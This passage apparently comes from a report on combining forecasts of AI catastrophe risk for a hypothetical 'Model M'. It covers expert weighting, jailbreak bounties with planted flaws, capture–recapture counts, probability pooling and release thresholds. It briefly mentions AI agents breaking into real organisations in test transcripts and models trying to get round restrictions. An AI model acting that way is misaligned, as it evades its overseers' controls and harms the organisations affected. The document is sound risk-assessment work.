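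A record of 300 forecasts can still miss large errors:

- **The true rate is 0.2%.** The source overstates the risk fivefold, but there is only a 55% chance that all 300 forecasts pass without an event.
- **The true rate is 2%.** The source understates the risk by half. An analyst would need at least seven events to reject 1%, and the chance of seeing that many is only 39%.

AI incidents are too rare and too closely linked to supply such a record. If 300 forecasts concern products built on ten underlying models, and products built on the same model all fail together, the record contains only ten independent forecasts. If each model had a 1% chance of failing, the record would show no failures about 90% of the time. A large number of trades doesn't solve this. Le's data included nearly five million political trades on Kalshi, but they concerned only about 850 events. Accounting for this overlap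 made the margins of error roughly 50 times as wide as treating every trade as independent.

### Records that might stand in

An analyst can instead score a source on events that happen more often. That record helps to calibrate the source on AI risks only if the source's errors have the same causes in both domains and its evidence about both is of similar quality. Le found that even traders on the same exchange behave differently in politics and weather markets, so a record in one domain may not apply to another. The analyst should also see every forecast, not just the ones the source chooses to show.

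**Smaller incidents.** Suppose 100 AI incidents a year cost more than $1 million, and the number falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in cost. Incidents above $1 billion would then happen 0.1 times a year. But if the number fell by a factor of 6.3 at each step, they would happen 0.4 times a year, and if it fell by a factor of 16, 0.025 times. Data on a hundred incidents would narrow the factor only to about that range, so the estimated rate of billion-dollar incidents would still be uncertain by a factor of 16. The extrapolation also assumes that small and large losses have similar causes, so data on small frauds are of little use for estimating the risk of an attack on a power grid.

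**Near misses.** The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 did limited damage but could have done more. Someone who had accurately forecast their number would have shown a good understanding of how often developers' controls fail. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe this way also requires knowing what share of near misses become catastrophes, and that share must stay roughly constant. The count also depends on monitoring, since a forecast that Anthropic's models would commit no break-ins in January would have looked correct for about seven months.

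**Evaluation results.** Forecasters can predict a model's test results before its developer publishes them. This yields dozens of answers within weeks, and the organisers can ask about unlikely results, such as a score that forecasters think the model has only a 1% chance of reaching. Good forecasts would be evidence that the forecasters understand what the model can do, but not that they can predict how many criminals will use it. Because the results all concern one model, a single surprise can spoil many forecasts.

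**Other rare technological harms.** The nuclear insurers mentioned earlier have a good record. It would carry over to AI if insurers could inspect models as closely as nuclear insurers inspected reactors, and if a model stayed in use long enough for the inspection to remain valid. Neither condition holds very well at present. AI catastrophe bonds have no record, so the only correction available for Model M's bond is to invert the coupon, as described earlier.

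For Model M, evaluation results seem the best of these substitutes, but only for estimating the probability that the model's help is enough. A separate record of smaller incidents would be more useful for estimating how many people attempt harm.

### Cooke's classical model

Experts who have no public track record can create one in an afternoon by answering seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, and the experts don't. This is the first step of the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and the experts had to estimate how many contained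 salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the 48 experts' best guesses was 533.

For each seed question, an expert usually gives three numbers, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers then calculate two scores.

The calibration score *C* starts from how far the expert's results are from these shares:

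*T* = 2*N* Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *s<sub>k</sub>* ln(*s<sub>k</sub>* / *p<sub>k</sub>*)

*N* is the number of seed questions, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of true answers that fell in band *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share expected in that band if the expert is perfectly calibrated. *C* is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. It is near 1 when the observed and expected shares match well and near 0 when they match badly.

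The information score *I* rewards narrow ranges. It is the average over the seed questions of

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* ln(*p<sub>k</sub>* / *r<sub>k</sub>*)

where *r<sub>k</sub>* is the fraction of the plausible range of answers that band *k* covers. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. The organisers normally choose the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the best score on the seed questions.

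Suppose Ruth and Paul answer ten seed questions. Paul's ranges are about half as wide as Ruth's, which roughly doubles his information score:

| | Truth below the range | Lower middle band | Upper middle band | Truth above the range | *C* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Paul | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2 |

The truth fell outside Paul's ranges six times in ten, when it should have fallen outside once. Ruth gets more than 99% of the weight, even without a cut-off. But a single answer can change her score a lot. If one of the answers in her upper middle band had been above her range, her *C* would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

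### The evidence for performance weights

Organisations have used the classical model to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate on the seed questions, so experts' estimates need checking.

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions easily beats a plain average when researchers test both methods on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that it did so in 44 of 45 early studies, but notes that success was measured by multiplying calibration by information, which is also the formula for the weights.

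A fairer test calculates the weights from some seed questions and checks them on the rest. Robert Clemen tried this on 14 studies, and the weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to calculate the weights and 20% to check them, and the weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, and the weights did better in 42. They also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and showed that the differences between experts were far too large to be luck.

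The weighted panels owed these wins to narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the plain averages. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5, so 0.43 isn't bad. But for someone deciding whether to release a model, a range that leaves out the truth is more dangerous than one that is too wide, so they might reasonably prefer the plain average. Cooke also co-wrote both of the larger tests, which used his method's own scoring rules to evaluate it.

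*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) used a proper scoring rule to weight experts in simulations. Weights without a cut-off had 13–19% less error than a plain average on new questions. Adding an optimised cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and these weights improved little or not at all on the plain average. This suggests using seed questions to reduce the influence of people like Paul, without letting one person decide the result.

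Critics also object that the weights depend too much on which seed questions the organisers choose. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's warning that ten questions are too few to judge calibration, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies use 7 to 21 seed questions.

Related questions make the problem worse. If a worldwide rise in terrorism surprises everyone, that one surprise may make an expert who answered eight questions about eight regions look badly calibrated. In three studies of this kind, Calleo estimated that 18–21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11–13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can give more information than about 15 independent ones.

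The classical model can test an expert's estimates of the quantities used to calculate a risk, such as the number of attackers or the hours they need, but it can't show whether events to which the expert assigns a 1% probability happen 1% of the time.

### Seed questions about AI models

In the Cybench pilot described earlier, two groups of experts saw the same hacking puzzles but disagreed about what the puzzles meant for real attacks. Seed questions could have helped show which group to trust, but Murray and colleagues reported none, and their later method weights every expert equally.

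A good seed question about AI has an answer that experts can't look up, and requires the same kind of judgement as the real question. The salmonella question has a close parallel. Before 30 July 2026, one could have asked how many break-ins at real organisations Anthropic would find in roughly 141,000 test transcripts. Its first answer was three. Other possible questions are:

- In an unpublished test on 50 simulated company networks, how many did the model take over?
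- How many hours did participants in a private bounty spend before they found the first narrow jailbreak?
- In an unfinished laboratory trial, how many of the novices with AI will complete every task?
- Of the next 100 ransomware attacks that a security firm investigates, in how many will it find malware written with AI?

The last question is the most relevant to the disagreement in the pilot, because it is about what real criminals do with a model. Solving times for hacking puzzles would be easier to collect, but the times for Cybench are already public, and they test knowledge of puzzles more than knowledge of crime.

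Organisers should take only a few questions from any one model, so that one surprising result doesn't ruin everyone's score. They could give the same questions to language models used as estimators, provided the answers are newer than those models' training data. Murray and colleagues found that their estimator's answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when it used two similar benchmarks, but an estimator can be consistent and still be wrong.

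### Developers' risk levels and past claims

To calibrate a verbal level such as "very low", an analyst first needs a range of probabilities for it, ideally from the developer. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that assigns each likelihood level a defined range of odds.

If the developer won't give a range, an analyst has to choose one and state it openly. For example, she might decide that "very low" is equally likely to mean 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% a year. Expected loss depends on the average of these values, 0.37%, rather than the middle one, 0.1%. For a $1 billion incident, that makes the expected loss $3.7 million a year instead of $1 million. The analyst should keep the same range for every report that uses the phrase, unless the developer says its meaning has changed.

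The next step is to compare the developer's past claims with what people found later. This works best with measurable claims, such as how often a model tries to get round restrictions. Suppose Model M's developer has made five such claims, and the rates found later were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10 times as high as claimed. The geometric mean of these ratios is about 2.3, which would raise the developer's estimate for Model M from 0.2% to about 0.45%. The full range of ratios gives 0.2% to 2%, which better reflects the uncertainty of relying on only five cases.

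The comparison must allow for time, because a claim from last month has had little chance to be proved wrong. An analyst could compare each claim as it stood one year after its publication. She should also record how hard people searched for errors. A developer that lets outsiders search its records will have more known errors than one that doesn't, so an analyst who corrects only for known errors would penalize it for being open.

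Even a long list of this kind contains no catastrophes. It shows whether a developer tends to understate things that can be counted, but an analyst who uses it to adjust the developer's judgement of catastrophic risk has to assume that this judgement errs in the same direction.

### Planted flaws and capture–recapture

If participants in a bounty find nothing, the safeguards could be strong or the participants could be weak searchers. To find out which, a developer can plant flaws and see how many the participants find. Suppose Model M's developer gives them a private copy with ten deliberate gaps in its filters, each of which allows a universal jailbreak, and they find six. If the real model had a flaw that was similarly hard to find, they would have had about a 60% chance of finding it.

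Suppose also that the developer thought there was a 50% chance that such a flaw existed. Its estimate after the null result depends on how many planted flaws the participants found:

| Planted flaws found | Chance that a real flaw remains |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9% |
| 6 of 10 | 29% |
| 1 of 10 | 47% |

If people find only one in ten planted flaws, their failure to find any real ones is almost no evidence that none exist, however many hours they spent searching. Planting ten flaws measures their success rate only roughly, because finding six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

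Making planted flaws realistic is the harder problem, because developers plant the kinds of flaws they can imagine and may not think of the dangerous ones. Old jailbreaks that outsiders discovered and never published are a better source. The developer can make those jailbreaks work again in the private copy, pay participants for each one they find and tell them to keep searching.

The same method works for checking people who review risk estimates. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only 37% of false estimates would still catch all three 5% of the time. A full test would also count how many genuine estimates the reviewer rejected.

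Capture–recapture doesn't require planting anything. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. For a bounty, two teams search the same model without communicating. Suppose team A finds 12 narrow jailbreaks, team B finds 10, and four are on both lists. Team B found a third of team A's jailbreaks, so it probably found about a third of all that exist:

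total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the teams found 18 different jailbreaks, which leaves about 12 that neither found. The estimated total of about 30 is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 20 if both teams had found six of the same jailbreaks, and 60 if they had found two.

The formula assumes that team B is equally likely to find a jailbreak whether or not team A found it. In practice, some jailbreaks are easy for everyone, and teams often use the same tools, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If one team specialises in biology and the other in hacking, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Someone also has to decide whether two slightly different methods count as the same jailbreak, and should do so before seeing how the decision affects the total.

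If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate. Universal jailbreaks are rare, so a developer that mainly worries about them will learn more from planted flaws.

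## How to weight and combine the sources

Even well-calibrated sources will disagree, so someone deciding whether to release a model needs a way to combine their estimates into one. For Model M, the market price implies 4%, the survey gives 2% and the developer gives 0.2%. The bond's coupon is consistent with a wide range of probabilities and the bounty's result isn't a probability of harm, so both come in later.

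### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. The simplest method is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, the pooled probability for Model M is (4% + 0.2% + 2%) / 3 ≈ 2.1%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the method multiplies the odds from *n* sources, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

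pooled odds = (0.0417 × 0.0020 × 0.0204)<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.0119

This gives 1.2%. The geometric mean responds more strongly to low probabilities, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. If the developer had said 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the linear pool would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Each method preserves a property that the other doesn't. The linear pool keeps the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives every event 33.3%, but the geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.4%. Rescaling would fix the total, but the probability of one event would then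 depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the sources are pooled before or after updating on new evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose Model M has a near miss, and everyone agrees that this is 50 times more likely if an incident is coming than if one isn't. The geometric mean then rises to 37% in either order. The linear pool rises to 51% if the sources are pooled first, but to 42% if each source updates its own figure first. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that no formula can have both properties. It also cites critics who think this matters little, because a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

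The choice between the linear pool and the geometric mean depends on why the sources disagree. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the linear pool is correct. The geometric mean can do better when some sources have seen more evidence than others. A reader's comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation in which experts watched the same events but stopped at different times. Those who had watched longest tended to give the most extreme probabilities, so a method that gave more weight to extreme probabilities was more accurate. The same reader says the geometric mean also consistently beats the linear pool on Metaculus questions.

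That evidence comes from ordinary forecasting questions scored for accuracy. The linear pool seems safer for calculating the expected loss from a disaster, because one very low figure can't cancel out the others.

How much weight to give the developer matters more than the choice of method. In this table, the market and the survey share the remaining weight equally:

| Weight on the developer's 0.2% | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
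|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| One third | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| One half | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Without the developer's estimate, the two methods give nearly the same result. Dropping the market or the survey instead would change the geometric mean much less, to 0.6% or 0.9% respectively.

### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. It can help because each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50% and two forecasters each estimate two thirds. The answer is two thirds if they used the same evidence, but if each found separate evidence that doubles the odds, the combined odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses these figures to show that the right amount of extremising ranges from none, when forecasters share all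 their information, to a lot, when they share none. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising.

Extremising helped in the geopolitical forecasting study by Atanasov and colleagues described earlier, but recent results with AI forecasters are mixed. Both of the following used a power of √3, or about 1.73:

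- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system with this adjustment beat superforecasters, even when the researchers chose the best adjustment for the humans. But the system also won with many other powers, so its victory isn't strong evidence for this one.
- *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the adjustment made an AI ensemble's Brier score 1.7% worse. It also made the ensemble's forecasts for events and their opposites less consistent with each other.

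The risk is much greater at low probabilities. If all three of Model M's sources had given 2% based on the same system card, the sensible combined figure would be 2%. Extremising with a power of √3 would turn it into 0.12%, cutting the expected loss by a factor of 17 without any new evidence. A mistake of this size would hardly change a Brier score.

Moving the average away from 50% can even move it in the wrong direction. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) analyses a version that moves the average away from the probability people started with. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence takes each of them down to 25%, the combined answer is 10%. If they start at 10% and independent evidence takes each of them up to 25%, the combined answer is 50%.

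For Model M, extremising the geometric mean away from 50% lowers it from 1.2% to 0.05%. If the usual risk for such a model is 0.5%, extremising away from that figure raises the mean to 2.2% instead. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 40, and nobody has reliable enough records to calculate the usual risk. It is better not to extremise estimates of AI catastrophes unless the sources clearly rely on separate evidence.

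### When sources repeat each other

Sources on AI risk rarely draw on independent evidence. Experts who answer surveys read the developer's system card, traders read the survey results, and AI forecasters read all of it. If the system card misses a flaw, all of their risk estimates will probably be too low.

A small example shows how much this reduces the value of a second source. Suppose a survey's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 2.7 and a market's by a factor of 4.5. On the scale of log odds, these are standard deviations of σ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and σ<sub>2</sub> = 1.5. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the covariance is ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>, and a combination that gives the survey weight *w* has an error variance of

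*w*²σ<sub>1</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²σ<sub>2</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>

The best weights depend heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the market | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | a factor of 2.3 |
| 0.33 | 22% | a factor of 2.6 |
| 0.67 | 0% | a factor of 2.7 |

At a correlation of 0.67, adding the market to the survey gains nothing. Equal weights would make the combination worse than the survey alone.

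Nobody can measure these correlations for AI catastrophes, but researchers have measured them in other fields. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines Covid-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control combined from many models. The combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, and the best single model had 33% less. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the combined forecast would have had about 97% less error than the baseline.

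AI forecasters are a particular problem because it costs so little to add another one. A common formula for how many independent sources *k* equally accurate ones are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasters built on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten built on different models are equivalent to about 2.2. A simulated market of ten honest copies was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for one copy alone.

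In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together they count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the typical correlation between people's errors at 0.1–0.3. Some of the 0.77 is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

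Spiro also checked whether people on Metaculus had moved towards the AI models' answers after ChatGPT came out. He found no significant influence after allowing for both the people and the models moving towards the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, so people may still be copying AI forecasts to some extent. The models may also have learned human mistakes from their training data, so people and models could make the same errors without consulting each other.

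A source that makes different errors from the others can be worth including even if it isn't the most accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every allowed way of drawing five forecasts from five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out of the best combination reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts were less like the others'. The test had only 113 questions and no confidence intervals, so the ranking could be partly luck.

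To avoid giving related sources too much weight, an organiser can average within each group of them before averaging across groups. Suppose a survey of experts gives 2% and nine similar AI systems each give 0.5%. A plain average of the ten is 0.65%, while treating the AI systems as one source gives 1.25%. The organiser can also ask experts for estimates before the developer publishes its own, and record what each expert had read.

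The ignorance that remains after pooling also depends on whether the experts' evidence overlaps. In an example from Lohn, two experts are each 70% ignorant about a catastrophe. If they hold independent evidence, a standard rule reduces their combined ignorance to 50%. If they have read the same articles, he recommends a form of logarithmic pooling, which leaves their combined ignorance at 70%.

### Treating each report as evidence

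Pooling treats the developer's 0.2% as a vote. One can instead ask how likely the developer would be to publish such a figure if the model were dangerous, and how likely if it were sound:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if sound)

This approach can start from the outsiders' figures. The corrections described in the previous section lower the market's 4% to about 1.1%. Averaging that with the survey's 2% gives about 1.5% by either method of averaging. Suppose this 1.5% reflects a 20% chance that Model M is dangerous and has a 5.5% risk of an incident, and an 80% chance that it is sound and has a 0.5% risk. Suppose also that developers of sound models publish a low figure 95% of the time, and that developers of dangerous models do so 80% of the time, because they have missed the danger or want to release the model anyway.

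| What the developer publishes | Chance that the model is dangerous | Risk of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 1.5% |
| A low figure | 17% | 1.4% |
| A high figure | 50% | 3.0% |

A low figure from the developer hardly changes the estimate, since most developers of dangerous models would publish one too, but a high figure doubles it. Adjusting the estimate this way seems better than giving a source with a stake in the result a fixed weight of one third.

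Independent checks would make a developer's low figure more informative. If outside evaluators could inspect the developer's records, so that only 20% of developers with dangerous models could still publish a low figure, a low figure would lower the estimated risk from 1.5% to 0.75%.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of updating for AI, with expert judgement as the starting point and test results as evidence. The likelihoods are hard to find, however. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes Bayesian pooling as natural but hard to apply, and impossible to compute in full generality. The 80% above is a guess, but an equal weight in a pool is also a guess about how informative the developer is. Critics can dispute the 80% more easily because it is written down.

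The approach doesn't remove the problem of shared evidence either. If the experts had already seen the developer's 0.2% when they answered, updating on it would count it twice.

### Where the bounty fits

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours doesn't mean the chance of harm is 0%, and the 70% chance that attackers find one in the next 10,000 hours isn't a probability of harm either. Including either number as a fourth source would make the linear pool meaningless. The pool would be 1.6% with the 0% and 19% with the 70%.

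The 70% belongs in the second link of the chain from attempt to harm. With the invented values used earlier for the other links, the chain gives:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone attempts it | 50% |
| The safeguards are passed | 70% |
| The model's help suffices | 20% |
| The attempt succeeds | 10% |
| **All four** | **0.7%** |

If the safeguards had failed completely, the risk would have been 1%, so the bounty makes little difference here. It would matter more if attackers put in less effort. If they searched for 1,000 hours, their chance of finding a jailbreak would be 29% and the risk would be about 0.3%.

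The other links are much less certain than they look in the table. A full model like those Murray and colleagues build can have tens of parts, and each part needs estimates for five levels of AI capability.

Suppose experts are 90% sure that the 50% is right to within a factor of two, and that the 20% and the 10% are each right to within a factor of three. If the errors in the three estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about 0.13% to 3.8%. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends would give a range from 0.04% to 12.6%, which is too wide because all three estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

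The mean of this distribution, which determines the expected loss, is about 1.2%. It is well above the median of 0.7% because the values above the median lie further from it than the values below.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. In this example, about 42% of the uncertainty comes from whether the model's help suffices, about 42% from whether the attempt succeeds, and 17% from the chance of an attempt. The developer would therefore learn more from a study of whether people can use the model's answers than from another estimate of how many criminals there are.

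This chain covers only misuse through a universal jailbreak. Harm from narrower jailbreaks or from the model's own unauthorised actions would add to the total.

### A combined figure for Model M

The different methods give these estimates:

| Method | Risk of an incident within a year |
|---|---|
| Three uncorrected sources | 1.2–2.1% |
| The same three after corrections | 1.0–1.2% |
| Market and survey only, uncorrected | 2.8–3.0% |
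| Market and survey only, after correcting the market | about 1.5% |
| The same, updated on the developer's low figure | 1.4% |
| Causal chain for misuse | 1.2% on average, with a range of 0.13–3.8% |

The second row uses a developer's figure of 0.45%, which has been corrected for the developer's past understatements. When the sources are corrected, choosing the linear pool or the geometric mean makes little difference.

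The bond's coupon implies an expected loss of 1.6% to 6%. Adding the bond to the corrected sources would raise their geometric mean to between 1.1% and 1.6%. The bond deserves little weight because its coupon is so hard to interpret, but it is a reason not to set the estimate below 1%.

A reasonable summary estimate is about 1.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 4%. The range is a judgement rather than a statistical interval. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because the methods share sources and several of the chain's values are invented. With real estimates, the chain could easily have given a very different answer.

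### Why the range matters for a release

If every incident cost exactly $1 billion, a risk of 1.5% would mean an expected loss of $15 million, however uncertain the 1.5% was. But the contract on Model M covers any incident of at least $1 billion, and the model may be more likely to cause an incident in the cases where the damage would be greatest.

Suppose an incident would cost $2 billion on average if Model M is sound and $50 billion if it is dangerous. With the probabilities used above, before the developer's report, the expected loss is:

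0.8 × 0.5% × $2 billion + 0.2 × 5.5% × $50 billion = $558 million

Nearly all of this expected loss comes from the one-in-five chance that the model is dangerous. Multiplying the overall risk of 1.5% by the average of the two sizes, $11.6 billion, gives only $174 million. Using a single probability and a single size can therefore understate the expected loss more than threefold.

A release rule could use the combined figure in three ways.

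With the $30 million of benefits and the $1 billion incident assumed earlier, the threshold for release is a 3% probability of an incident. The best estimate is 1.5%, so the developer would release the model. The developer has to choose the pooling method before it sees the estimates, because otherwise an executive could pick the method that gave the answer she wanted. For example, if the threshold were 2%, the linear pool of the uncorrected sources would be above it and their geometric mean would be below it.

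The developer should consider more tests when the range of risk estimates crosses the threshold. Here the top of the range, 4%, is above it, so more evidence could change the decision. If an incident costs $1 billion, releasing Model M now is worth $30 million − $15 million = $15 million on average. With a perfect test, the developer would release only a sound model, which is worth 0.8 × ($30 million − $5 million) = $20 million on average. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 million for such a test, including the cost of any delay. With the larger losses above, an untested release would lose $528 million on average, while releasing only after a passed test would gain $16 million. Testing first is then far better, even though the risk of an incident is still 1.5%.

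**Disagreement as a warning.** The geometric mean doesn't show how much the sources disagree. Model M's three estimates have the same geometric mean as three estimates of 1.2% would, even though the market's 4% is 20 times the developer's 0.2%. A rule could require an explanation whenever the highest and lowest estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Some gaps have harmless causes, such as the cost of tying up money in No contracts, and the corrections reduce Model M's gap to a factor of about four. A gap that remained might mean that the developer knows something reassuring or that the traders know something alarming. Agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right, because people who read the same system card will often give similar ones.

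### Once developers know the weights

A developer that knows the formula can choose its estimate to push the combined figure toward the result it wants. The geometric mean is especially easy to exploit. If Model M's developer claimed a risk of one in a million instead of 0.2%, the geometric mean would drop from 1.2% to under 0.1%, while the linear pool would drop only from 2.1% to 2.0%.

A lower limit on each source's figure would prevent this, but the limit has to suit the subject. Aitchison and colleagues keep combined forecasts between 5% and 95%, which is sensible for their tournament questions. The same limits would raise every estimate for Model M to 5%.

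Developers can also manipulate the likelihood approach, though less directly. Once they learn that a high figure doubles the estimated risk and leads to more tests, those with dangerous models will publish fewer high figures. If they published low figures 95% of the time, as often as developers of safe models do, a low figure would provide no information and the estimate would stay at 1.5%. An analyst would have to keep revising the likelihoods as developers adapted.

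Ignoring developers' figures would give developers more reason to influence the other sources. A developer could offer a small reward for a bounty, define success narrowly or leave worrying results out of the system card that experts read. Lowering the price on a thin market costs very little, as the earlier examples showed. Treating disagreement between sources as a warning would also give a developer a reason to make the other sources agree with its own figure.

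Keeping the exact weights secret might make the combined estimate harder to manipulate, but outsiders couldn't then check whether a regulator had applied them fairly. It is probably better to publish the rule and make the inputs harder to influence. An independent body could choose the experts, run the bounty and survey people before the developer announces its estimate. It could also audit a random sample of the developer's claims and, if they turned out to be wrong, give less weight to that developer's later low estimates of risk.
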